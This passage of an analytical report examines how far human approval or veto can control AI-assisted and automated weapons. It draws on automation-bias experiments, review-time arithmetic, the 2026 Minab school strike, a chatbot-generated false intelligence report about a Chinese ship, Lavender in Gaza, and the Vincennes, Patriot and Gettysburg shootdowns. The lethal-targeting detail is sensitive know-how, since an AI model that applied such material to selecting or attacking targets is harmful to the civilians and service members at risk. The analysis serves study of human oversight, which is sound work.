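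Jamieson and Skraaning examined the results from complex workplaces and doubt that the ranking method can support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness. Their doubt is reasonable, because the method treats all statistically significant differences alike, whatever their size, and counts every non-significant difference as a tie.

The meta-analysis is best known for placing the danger at the step where a machine moves beyond analysing information to choosing the action. Among the six experiments that compared aids on either side of this step, the correlation between automation and recovery from failure was −0.90. However, only two of the six seem to have measured recovery, and Manzey and colleagues ran both. The step may well matter, but despite the strong correlation, two experiments by one group are weak support for a general rule that a human should choose a weapon's target.

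In a task closer to combat, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared ways of dividing the work between a pilot and a computer. When the computer found and identified the target but the pilot kept control of weapon release, pilots responded faster in a monitoring task than they did under full automation. This suggests that making the final decision kept them more alert. The study measured reaction times and tracking errors, so it does not show that they chose better targets.

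Fatigue may affect awareness in a less visible way. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested active-duty US personnel trained to search sonar images for threats on the seabed. The researchers kept them awake for more than 24 hours and analysed results from 36. Each person did one session without software while alert, and three more with software that highlighted possible targets as they grew increasingly tired. The software missed some real targets and highlighted some harmless objects, and its error rates stayed the same throughout.

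Detection held steady across the three sessions with the software, though it was no better than in the session without it. The operators got worse at telling their good calls from their bad ones, and they became more confident in their false alarms. In real missions the navy uses these confidence ratings to help decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so a tired operator could mislead her commander even while her detection rate looks normal. The experiment had no session in which tired operators worked without the software, so it cannot show whether the software protected them from fatigue or whether their detection would have held steady anyway.

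### Showing the machine's doubt

Designers often hope to reduce over-reliance by showing the supervisor how sure the software is. A general warning that the software can be wrong does little. Holbrook's robot told participants at the start that it could make mistakes, and most followed it anyway. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) describes a virtual drone flight in which participants see a coloured reticle over each object and are likewise warned that the AI behind it is imperfect. Such a warning applies equally to every cue, so it gives people no reason to doubt one cue more than another.

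Information about the adviser's testing has more effect, at least on people who know how to use it. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing. Matched members of the public made no such distinction. In the full nine-country survey, the same wording increased switching to AI advice by only about 1.7 percentage points. However, these labels described the adviser as a whole, whereas a confidence score on a drone's display would change from one aircraft to the next.

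A score for each object could help more, but checking doubtful cases takes time. On the road where one object in a hundred is a target, the drone's classifier raised 293 flags, and 198 of them were wrong. Suppose a display marks 180 of the 293 as doubtful, and 160 of those are wrong. At two minutes each, checking the marked flags would take six hours. Even if the supervisor caught all 160 mistakes, 38 of the 113 unmarked flags, about one in three, would still be wrong, and she would be more inclined to trust them because they were unmarked. The designer could mark fewer flags to save time, but then more mistakes would go unmarked.

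Smith and colleagues also describe a "cry wolf" effect in earlier simulations with unmanned aircraft, where operators responded less reliably to alerts from a system that raised many false alarms. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made people check the machine's output for themselves.

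Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone experiments committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most changed it when the robot gave a different one. Committing to an answer first probably reduces over-reliance more when people have reliable information to base their answer on.

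Knowing about a system's weakness does not make up for missing information. In a simulated infantry task, a ten-second delay in updating the positions of friendly soldiers made a tracking display much less useful, whether or not participants knew about the delay. Showing the machine's uncertainty is therefore most useful when the supervisor can get more information.

### From volunteers to trained crews

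Experience in a task seems to protect people only partly from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

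This experience was with mammograms, whereas the West Point cadets had lessons about AI and about military decisions. Experience and lessons may protect people in different ways, and neither experiment can separate the effect of training from the effects of other differences between its groups. A clearer test would randomly assign half of a group of cadets to a course on the errors of targeting software, then have everyone identify the same aircraft. Testing serving weapon crews would also help, since the cadets were about 22 and had not yet commanded anyone.

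Laboratory experiments probably exaggerate the problem in some ways. Volunteers have less at stake than a crew that could kill civilians, and they usually work alone, without a legal adviser or a second sensor. Experimenters also choose images that are hard to judge. Real crews may behave worse in other ways, because they work long shifts under pressure to act quickly, and an enemy may be trying to deceive them.

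The most important difference between these experiments and military use may be how often the machine is wrong. About half of the advice in the robot and aircraft experiments was wrong or random, whereas a system that an army would buy should make far fewer errors on each object it examines. But a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Smith and colleagues note that people also tend to stop searching sooner when there is seldom anything to find. Half of the pictures in Holbrook's task had an enemy symbol, compared with one in a hundred objects on the drone's road.

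Reproducing such conditions in a laboratory would take a lot of time. If the software mislabelled one object in 200, a participant would have to judge 2,000 objects to encounter ten mistakes. At 30 seconds each, that would take nearly 17 hours per person, whereas the West Point cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes.

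## How much uncertainty can human approval of each attack tolerate?

When a human must approve each attack, doubt about a target does no harm if the approver notices it and either resolves it or refuses. If the drone's supervisor needs four minutes to get another view of the load under the tarpaulin, and the vehicle stays for an hour, the delay makes almost no difference.

An operator who approves each attack can also respond to changes in the surroundings since the mission began. If the morning's intelligence described a farmhouse as empty but a new image shows washing on the line, she has reason enough to hold fire. Her information must stay true until the missile lands, which is more likely for a vehicle in an empty field than for one in a busy yard.

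### What defeats approval

Even a careful approver can miss errors caused by old data, because an old record may look as complete as a new one. Suppose that 1 per cent of the buildings on a target list change their use each year. After seven years, about 7 per cent will have changed (1 − 0.99⁷), or about 68 buildings on a list of 1,000. An approver with only seven-year-old pictures will find none of these changes, however carefully she studies them. She needs to know how old the pictures are and be able to order new ones.

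Hidden sources cause a similar problem. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the ICRC, Arthur Holland Michel warns that one complex system can merge several analyses into a single output, where people used to take part in each step. The user can then only approve or reject the plan, in effect deciding whether to trust the system. If one of the analyses rests on a rumour, the user cannot identify that analysis and discount it.

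When the link breaks, a drone that needs approval holds its fire and may let a real launcher escape. A commander who loses many targets this way may start giving permission in advance to attack anything the software labels a launcher. The mission would then run under limits set in advance, even if everyone still described it as having a human in the loop.

### Review time per target

More targets leave less time to review each one. The average review time is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of targets. Ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts have 7,200 minutes in total. The last column of the table is based on an assumed two hours for a thorough check, with a recent image and a call to someone outside the team.

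| Targets per day | Minutes per target with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for two hours per target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 144 | 9 |
| 100 | 72 | 17 |
| 500 | 14.4 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 167 |
| 3,000 | 2.4 | 500 |

Hiring more reviewers does not give the person who makes the final decision more time. One commander who approves 1,000 attacks in a 12-hour shift has 43 seconds for each, whether ten analysts or 167 prepared the files.

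Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. If the ten spent one minute on each of 900 routine targets, they would have 63 minutes for each of the other 100. This works only if someone can tell in advance which 100 are doubtful, and a building with a tidy but outdated record could easily be classed as routine.

Software tends to make the shortage worse because it speeds up finding targets more than checking them. Holland Michel cites estimates that finding and analysing a target, which once took hours, could take minutes. If a headquarters used that speed to propose ten times as many targets and kept the same reviewers, each target would get a tenth as much of their attention.

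### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, reported for the Associated Press that the missile was American and the strike was the deadliest reported in the war. Reported death tolls differ. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the toll at 175 or more.

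The Pentagon had still not released its inquiry by 26 November, so the explanation of what went wrong comes from current and former officials who spoke to journalists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* account. American records classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

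As with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, someone in the US government had better information than the people who approved the target. The database makes such errors likely because it dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The number of targets may have contributed. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor, an average of one every 86 seconds. They had help from Palantir's Maven Smart System. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says the system analyses satellite, drone, radar and other intelligence data to identify potential targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that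 day. Neither figure shows how long anyone spent reviewing the school. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had reviewed targets before the war began, so many first-day targets probably received far more than 86 seconds of attention.

Maven's role in this strike is unclear. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both could be true, but what that human saw would still matter more. If the file listed the site as a "naval facility" and included an old, undated picture, the approver had little reason to refuse, whether the recommendation came from Maven or a colleague.

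It is also hard to say whether more time would have saved the school. A slow review of the same file would have failed too. However, Σγούρδου (2026), a Greek summary of CNN's July reporting, says that US personnel ignored warnings in the database about old data. If so, the approvers could have picked out this target for a longer check. American procedure also includes an optional step, target vetting, that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone did it.

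Palantir has since changed Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026). Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which notes that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. The value of these checks depends on the data they use. Rereading the same database would turn up the same naval facility, but a comparison with a public service such as Google Maps, which the *Los Angeles Times* account raises as a possibility, could find a school and send the case to a person.

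### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) sets out the reported sequence. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence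 and halted the operation.

All of this rests on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source's claim that the episode "almost started a war" is an opinion about what would have followed. Keating adds that the CNN report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light.

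To Keating, the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. If the sources are right, that description fits the analyst. It fits the officers who planned the boarding less well, because they may not have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo. They had a document in the usual format and treated it as a colleague's work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the underlying sources. A note in the report disclosing the chatbot's role would have given readers a reason to check sooner, but CNN found no single US military standard for verifying AI-generated information.

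Requiring human approval did stop this operation, though late. It helped that a cargo ship at 15 knots covers less than 30 kilometres in an hour and that a boarding takes time to prepare. If the same report had supported a missile strike, the officials might have had only minutes to re-examine the intelligence behind it.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that, according to the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, used AI to mark people in Gaza as suspected Hamas members whom the military could bomb. The magazine's April 2024 report, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence, as Keating summarises it, that the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the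 person was male.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian* that month. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts conflict over the software's purpose, but they could both be accurate about the reviews, since the directives could require an independent examination even if some officers spent only 20 seconds on it.

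If the officers' figures are right, up to 100 of every 1,000 people the software recommended as targets would be wrongly marked. Checking that each target is a man would catch only the women among them. If ten of the 100 were women, the officers would still approve 90 wrong targets out of 990, or 9.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without any review. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 people an hour. Allowing two minutes each would improve the result only if the officer used the extra time to examine evidence about whether the man belonged to Hamas.

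### What these cases show about weapons

Maven, the chatbot and Lavender gave people information or recommendations, and people ordered the operations, so none of the three was an autonomous weapon system. But the supervisor of a drone that waits for approval before attacking is in much the same position as those people. She also has to judge a conclusion that software has drawn from sources she may not be able to see.

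A drone has the advantage of being at the scene. A live camera over Minab might have shown a playground, whereas an approver in a headquarters had to rely on the file. But the drone's supervisor usually has less time. The three cases also provide no evidence about broken links, because none involved someone trying to approve a remote weapon's attack over a jammed radio.

Publicly reported cases cannot show how often human approval fails. Journalists investigate a destroyed school, but they seldom hear about a strike that an analyst cancelled because the picture looked wrong. A fair estimate would need records of every refusal and of what the refused targets turned out to be, and armed forces rarely publish either.

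### The case for and against prior approval

Defenders of prior approval can point to errors that people have caught. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computerised warning of an American missile launch to be false and decided not to alert his superiors. The officials who halted the boarding of the Chinese ship also stopped an operation based on a machine's mistake. In both cases the approver's doubt was enough to prevent an attack or a confrontation, and nobody had to send a stop command in time.

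Critics reply that human approval is often nominal. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. A nominal check may also make other people less careful, because the analyst and the commander each rely on the other to catch errors.

This is a good reason not to treat a signature as proof of control, but it is a weak argument for removing the approver. An autonomous weapon using the Minab record would have attacked the same building, with one fewer chance for anyone to object. The better argument against requiring approval is that waiting for it can be dangerous or can lose important targets. The strength of that argument depends on the target.

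The argument for speed is fairly weak when the targets are fixed buildings. The ICRC notes in its comments on Holland Michel's report that slowing down to allow "tactical patience" is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. The war in Iran was still going on nine months after the strike, and by July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that its target list was mostly exhausted. A commander who wanted surprise on the first day had a reason to hit many sites at once, but planners could have ordered new pictures of those sites beforehand. An hour's delay matters much more when the target is a mobile launcher about to fire.

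A commander could restore much of the value of approval by limiting attacks to the number that the available reviewers can properly check. Ten reviewers who work 12-hour shifts and spend two hours on each target can check 60 targets a day. Any further targets require more reviewers or have to wait. At least one reviewer should also use a source that the software did not use.

Checks after attacks would help too. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He thinks checking the decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. These checks come too late for the people in the building, but they would give later approvers an error rate based on real attacks.

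### Approval and the five kinds of uncertainty

The ratings below assume a working link, a few dozen attacks a day and an approver who can consult a source other than the software.

| Kind of uncertainty | How much approval can tolerate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Much | The approver can ask for another view or refuse, though not if every source repeats the same old record. |
| Context | A moderate amount | She can check the surroundings, but people may arrive after her last image. |
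| Time and place | Much | She knows where each attack will happen and roughly when, provided her permission expires quickly. |
| Behaviour | A little | She can refuse an odd recommendation, but seldom knows how the software performs in new conditions. |
| Unforeseen situations | A little to a moderate amount | She may notice something that no designer considered, but only if it reaches her screen. |

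A rise to 1,000 attacks a day would lower some of these ratings more than others. An approver with 43 seconds for each attack would still know where every missile was going, so approval would keep most of its advantage on time and place. But she would no longer have time to order a second image or call an observer on the ground, so she could tolerate almost no doubt about the target and its surroundings.

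## How much uncertainty can a supervisor with a veto tolerate?

Unlike an approver, a supervisor with a veto has to act to prevent an attack. If she were still unsure about the tarpaulin when time ran out, the drone over the farm track would fire. To protect the farm workers, she would have to send a stop command before then, even while in doubt.

### Why defenders treat silence as consent

Armed forces rely on a supervisor's veto mainly in air and missile defence, where approving each shot can be too slow. Suppose 40 drones come into range of a base over two minutes. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each interception can approve 24, so 16 get through even if she makes no mistakes. If she has a veto instead, the system can fire at all 40 without waiting for her, and she can use the two minutes to check the few that look odd. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion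 piece about the war in Ukraine, argues that requiring approval for every interception in a mass attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance.

Whether it does depends on what else is in the air. In the table below, a system flags 100 radar tracks as hostile. The supervisor has time to judge only half of them but always judges correctly.

| Airspace | Flags that are right | Result with approval | Result with a veto |
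|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sea | 98 of 100 | 49 threats get through, no mistaken shots | No threats get through, 1 mistaken shot |
| Shared with friendly and civilian aircraft | 60 of 100 | 30 threats get through, no mistaken shots | No threats get through, 20 mistaken shots |

When nobody can judge a track in time, firing does less harm than holding fire only if the odds that the flag is right exceed the harm of a mistaken shot divided by the harm of a missed threat. If shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft is ten times as bad as letting one drone through, the flag must be right more than 91 per cent of the time (10/11). The flag meets that threshold over the empty sea but not in the shared airspace. A crew who expect a missile to sink their ship may regard the two harms as equal, and would then fire on anything above 50 per cent, which is much weaker evidence than an airline passenger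 would want.

A fixed base has some advantages because its crew can learn what normal traffic looks like, and its commander can close the airspace or tell friendly pilots which route to use. A ship on the open sea may have little traffic to learn, and its radar can detect aircraft from a long way off. An aircraft flying at 380 knots that is first detected 200 nautical miles away takes about half an hour to arrive. Near a coast with a busy airfield, the same radar gives far less warning.

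### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. The ship's radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. About seven minutes later the captain decided to fire, and two missiles destroyed the aircraft with some 290 people on board. Most of the account below comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

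The Aegis system tracked aircraft and guided the ship's missiles, but it did not launch them by itself. The captain turned a firing key, and other operators had to press buttons in the right order. One of the ship's close-in guns was in automatic mode, but with a "hold fire" setting on. The shootdown was therefore a failure of prior approval, although two features of the ship's procedures worked like a veto.

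Standing instructions told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an aircraft was assumed hostile until someone showed it was harmless. The captain also used "command by negation", in which subordinates carry on unless their commander overrules them. He kept the decision to fire for himself, but left the air picture to a trusted officer and concentrated on the gunboats.

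The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending to attack them. An operator had picked up a military identification code, probably from a different aircraft, and crew members then reported that the approaching aircraft was losing height and gaining speed. The ship's recorded data shows that the approaching aircraft climbed steadily and transmitted only a civilian code. According to General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, the air warfare officer could have seen the climb on his console.

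Medical experts suggested that the crew member who kept reporting a descent had rejected data that did not fit his expectations. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, attributes the error to a reused track number. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number now belonged to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The ship's data offers some support for this explanation. It shows an operator selecting track 4474 when it was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later recalled the airliner's speed as about 450 knots, when its recorded speed was about 380.

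Crist estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide, although the captain had known about a possible threat for about four minutes. During that time, an officer on the Vincennes stood up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had also concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not say so because he assumed that the more advanced Aegis ship had better information. The Vincennes captain therefore lacked a piece of independent evidence that he badly needed.

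The senior reviewers found no culpable conduct on the ship. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, placed the main responsibility on Iran for starting the gunboat battle and letting an airliner fly into it. He said Aegis had worked as designed but recommended better displays, partly because the large screens did not show altitude. Crowe and Crist belonged to the chain of command that had sent the ship there, so their views on blame deserve less weight than the timed recordings.

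Crist and Crowe disagreed about the false report of a descent. Crist thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it decided the outcome, because the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that he had to assume was hostile. If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude would not have saved the airliner, and the assumption of hostility was the more serious fault. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

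### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot batteries in Iraq came closer to true supervision with a veto. They shot down a British fighter in March 2003 and an American one in April. The Defense Science Board described their operating protocol as "largely automatic", but its published summary does not give the mode each battery was in when it fired or how many seconds the crew had.

The crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against radar-homing missiles, but they had no assignment to defend against aircraft. One of the fighters had been classified as a ballistic missile and the other as a radar-homing missile, so a crew who trusted the classification believed that they or the people they were protecting were under attack. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system.

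Enemy missiles came only about once every three days on average. The crews had some reason to want a fast system because each missile left little time to respond, but they had much less reason to leave it on automatic between attacks.

Besides the poor identification equipment and weak communications, the board blamed a mismatch between the system's protocols, displays and software and the conditions in Iraq. It called for more operator control and for safe corridors through which friendly aircraft could return. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing that year had already recommended manual operation and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". In air defence, an autonomous unit usually means a battery fighting without a link to its headquarters, so this warning probably concerned isolation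 as well as automation.

Manual operation would not have given an isolated crew any new information. If the screen showed a ballistic missile and nobody could tell the crew otherwise, they might well have decided to fire themselves. Return corridors address the problem more directly, because they give a crew reason to doubt any "missile" that seems to be following a friendly aircraft's route.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

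On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on aircraft from its own strike group in the Red Sea. Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking the group. It had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Within about a minute, the Gettysburg launched missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of one ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

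The crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed and two systems were working. These were the friend-or-foe system, which sends an aircraft a coded question and waits for a reply, and Link 16, a data network through which aircraft share their positions. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The friend-or-foe equipment had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the people on watch did not know it was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.

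A missing reply is good evidence of a threat only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. Suppose that one unidentified track in 11 is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft, that missiles never reply, and that friendly aircraft fail to reply 2 per cent of the time. A silent track then has an 83 per cent chance of being a missile. If faulty equipment makes friendly aircraft fail to reply half the time, the chance falls to 17 per cent, but a crew who do not know about the fault will still put it at 83 per cent. The captain of the Vincennes similarly counted the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings against it, although nobody knows whether the pilot heard them.

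Public accounts of the investigation omit which mode Aegis was in and how long the captain had. They treat the shots as his decision, so this was another case of prior approval aboard the ship. His superiors on the carrier held the veto. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which the retired Aegis captain Kevin Eyer wrote before the Navy published its findings, explains that the strike group's commander also used command by negation. The commander or his battle watch captain could have stopped the engagement with a word.

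The first sign of trouble reached the carrier at 11:25 p.m. GMT, when someone noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles by 11:26, so a prompt order could at best have prevented the second launch.

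Eyer's account suggests that other people had the information they needed to stop the attack. He writes that one operator on the Gettysburg had received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. Another had recognised its radar emissions, but he apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier had also announced that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the Navy's findings. They are consistent with the investigators' criticism, described in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), that crew members failed to voice concerns and relied too much on the ship's technology.

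The investigators put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and no "forceful backup", meaning people who speak up firmly when something seems wrong. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and it found that the problem with the friend-or-foe system affected other ships too. A different captain might have held fire, but he would have seen the same misleading information on his screen.

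### Octopus and defence against drones

The Cipher Brief describes a more recent example, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, as a drone designed to find and destroy Russian drones in the air without a human approving each interception. The article compares it to the "operator-supervised" weapons in the US directive, but gives no figures on how often operators step in or Octopus picks the wrong target. It adds that autonomy in most of today's systems helps with final guidance, navigation through jamming or collision avoidance, and seldom with choosing targets. If an operator chooses the target and Octopus only steers itself in the final approach, it works under prior approval.

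Either way, this kind of defence can tolerate more uncertainty about what it is shooting at than the Patriot batteries could. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, and its own small attack drones can cost as little as $400. Destroying one by mistake does little harm compared with letting a Russian drone reach a block of flats, so firing when nobody objects makes sense even if many of the flags are wrong. It would make less sense if a Ukrainian helicopter were in the same airspace, because a mistaken shot could kill its crew.

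Bases inside the United States usually have civilian aircraft nearby. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports on a memo of 28 September in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, tells officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone requests as operational risks. He also seeks to cut the time needed to authorise tested software from months to days or weeks. Tests at a remote range may reveal little about how a system behaves beside an airport, and faster reviews leave less time to find out, though delay is certainly dangerous too when hostile drones are flying over a base. The memo also assigns a task force to store technical data and hazard assessments, which could help if crews at one base learn about mistakes made at another.

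It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether a veto works. A supervisor who stops none of 500 interceptions may have a very accurate system, or she may have given up checking. The Cipher Brief proposes treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign. For a veto, a better check would be to insert simulated friendly aircraft into exercises and count how many the supervisor saves. If she saved only three out of ten, her commander would know not to rely on her when real aircraft were returning.

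### How many machines can one person supervise?

A supervisor with several machines has to divide her attention between them. Robotics researchers estimate her capacity from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably unattended, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. The approximate number of machines that she can supervise is

capacity = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

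If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention, it takes up ten of every 70 seconds of a supervisor's time, so one person can supervise seven such drones (60/10 + 1). In a confusing environment, such as a town full of vehicles that resemble the target, the drone might need help after only 15 seconds. Capacity then falls to 2.5, or two drones in practice. If each problem also took 20 seconds to resolve, the supervisor could manage only one. Situation uncertainty can therefore overload a supervisor even if the number of drones stays the same.

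The formula generously assumes that the machines are identical and independent, and that the supervisor notices at once when one needs her. It also leaves out the time she needs to work out what is happening each time she switches between machines. This can be considerable, because people who only monitor a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing. If each switch took five seconds, her capacity in the easy environment would fall from seven drones to five (60/15 + 1).

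More seriously, the formula assumes that the machines never need attention at the same time. If seven drones each need ten seconds in every 70, but at random moments, a drone that needs attention will find at least one of the other six already needing it about 60 per cent of the time (1 − (6/7)⁶). A surveillance drone can circle while it waits, but a weapon that announces an attack and allows ten seconds for a veto will fire before the supervisor gets to it. The time condition applies to each attack separately, so a capacity that is adequate on average may still leave many attacks unsupervised.

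Problems also tend to occur together, because the machines share software and surroundings. Smoke over the road could disrupt all seven drones' sensors at once. If the supervisor spent ten seconds on each drone, she would reach the last one after a minute. If all seven had announced attacks with a ten-second veto window, she could check only one before the other six went ahead. A single command to stop the whole group would help, provided she realised quickly enough that the problem was shared. She would also have to be willing to give up all seven attacks, some of which might stop real threats.

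### What swarm trials measured

Swarm trials have reached far more vehicles per person than the formula suggests. OFFSET, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran until 2021, aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 drones and ground robots in cities. Researchers at Oregon State University who took part concluded that one person could direct a swarm of more than 100 vehicles, although the commander's estimated workload sometimes exceeded their threshold for overload.

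The commander could give a group of vehicles a prepared task, such as surrounding a building, and software divided the work among them, so she did not attend to each one. This saves attention when the group's behaviour is predictable and the task suits the situation. But the vehicles carried no live weapons, and directing a swarm through a mission is a different task from spotting the one vehicle that is about to attack the wrong target. If each of 100 armed drones announced an attack every ten minutes, the supervisor would face an average of one every six seconds. If each check took ten seconds, she could examine at most 60 per cent of the attacks, however the software grouped the drones.

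A commander can reduce behaviour uncertainty by finding out beforehand what subordinates intend to do. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them from the US Army's research laboratory, describe "back briefings" in which subordinates explain in detail how they will carry out an order, so that the commander can correct misunderstandings. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the air defence briefing had not gone to every unit involved. A swarm could similarly display its planned routes and targets before launch. That would reduce uncertainty about the behaviour its designers expected, but much less about how it would respond to something the plan did not include.

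### A veto and the five kinds of uncertainty

These ratings assume a fixed defensive system with a working stop command, an attentive supervisor and only a few attacks at a time.

| Kind of uncertainty | How much a veto can tolerate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A little in shared airspace, much where nearly every track is hostile | If she cannot resolve her doubt in time, the system fires. |
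| Context | A little | She can switch the system off when she expects friendly aircraft, but she seldom has time to check what is near each target. |
| Time and place | A moderate amount | She does not know when an attack will come, but the system's range limits where it can happen. |
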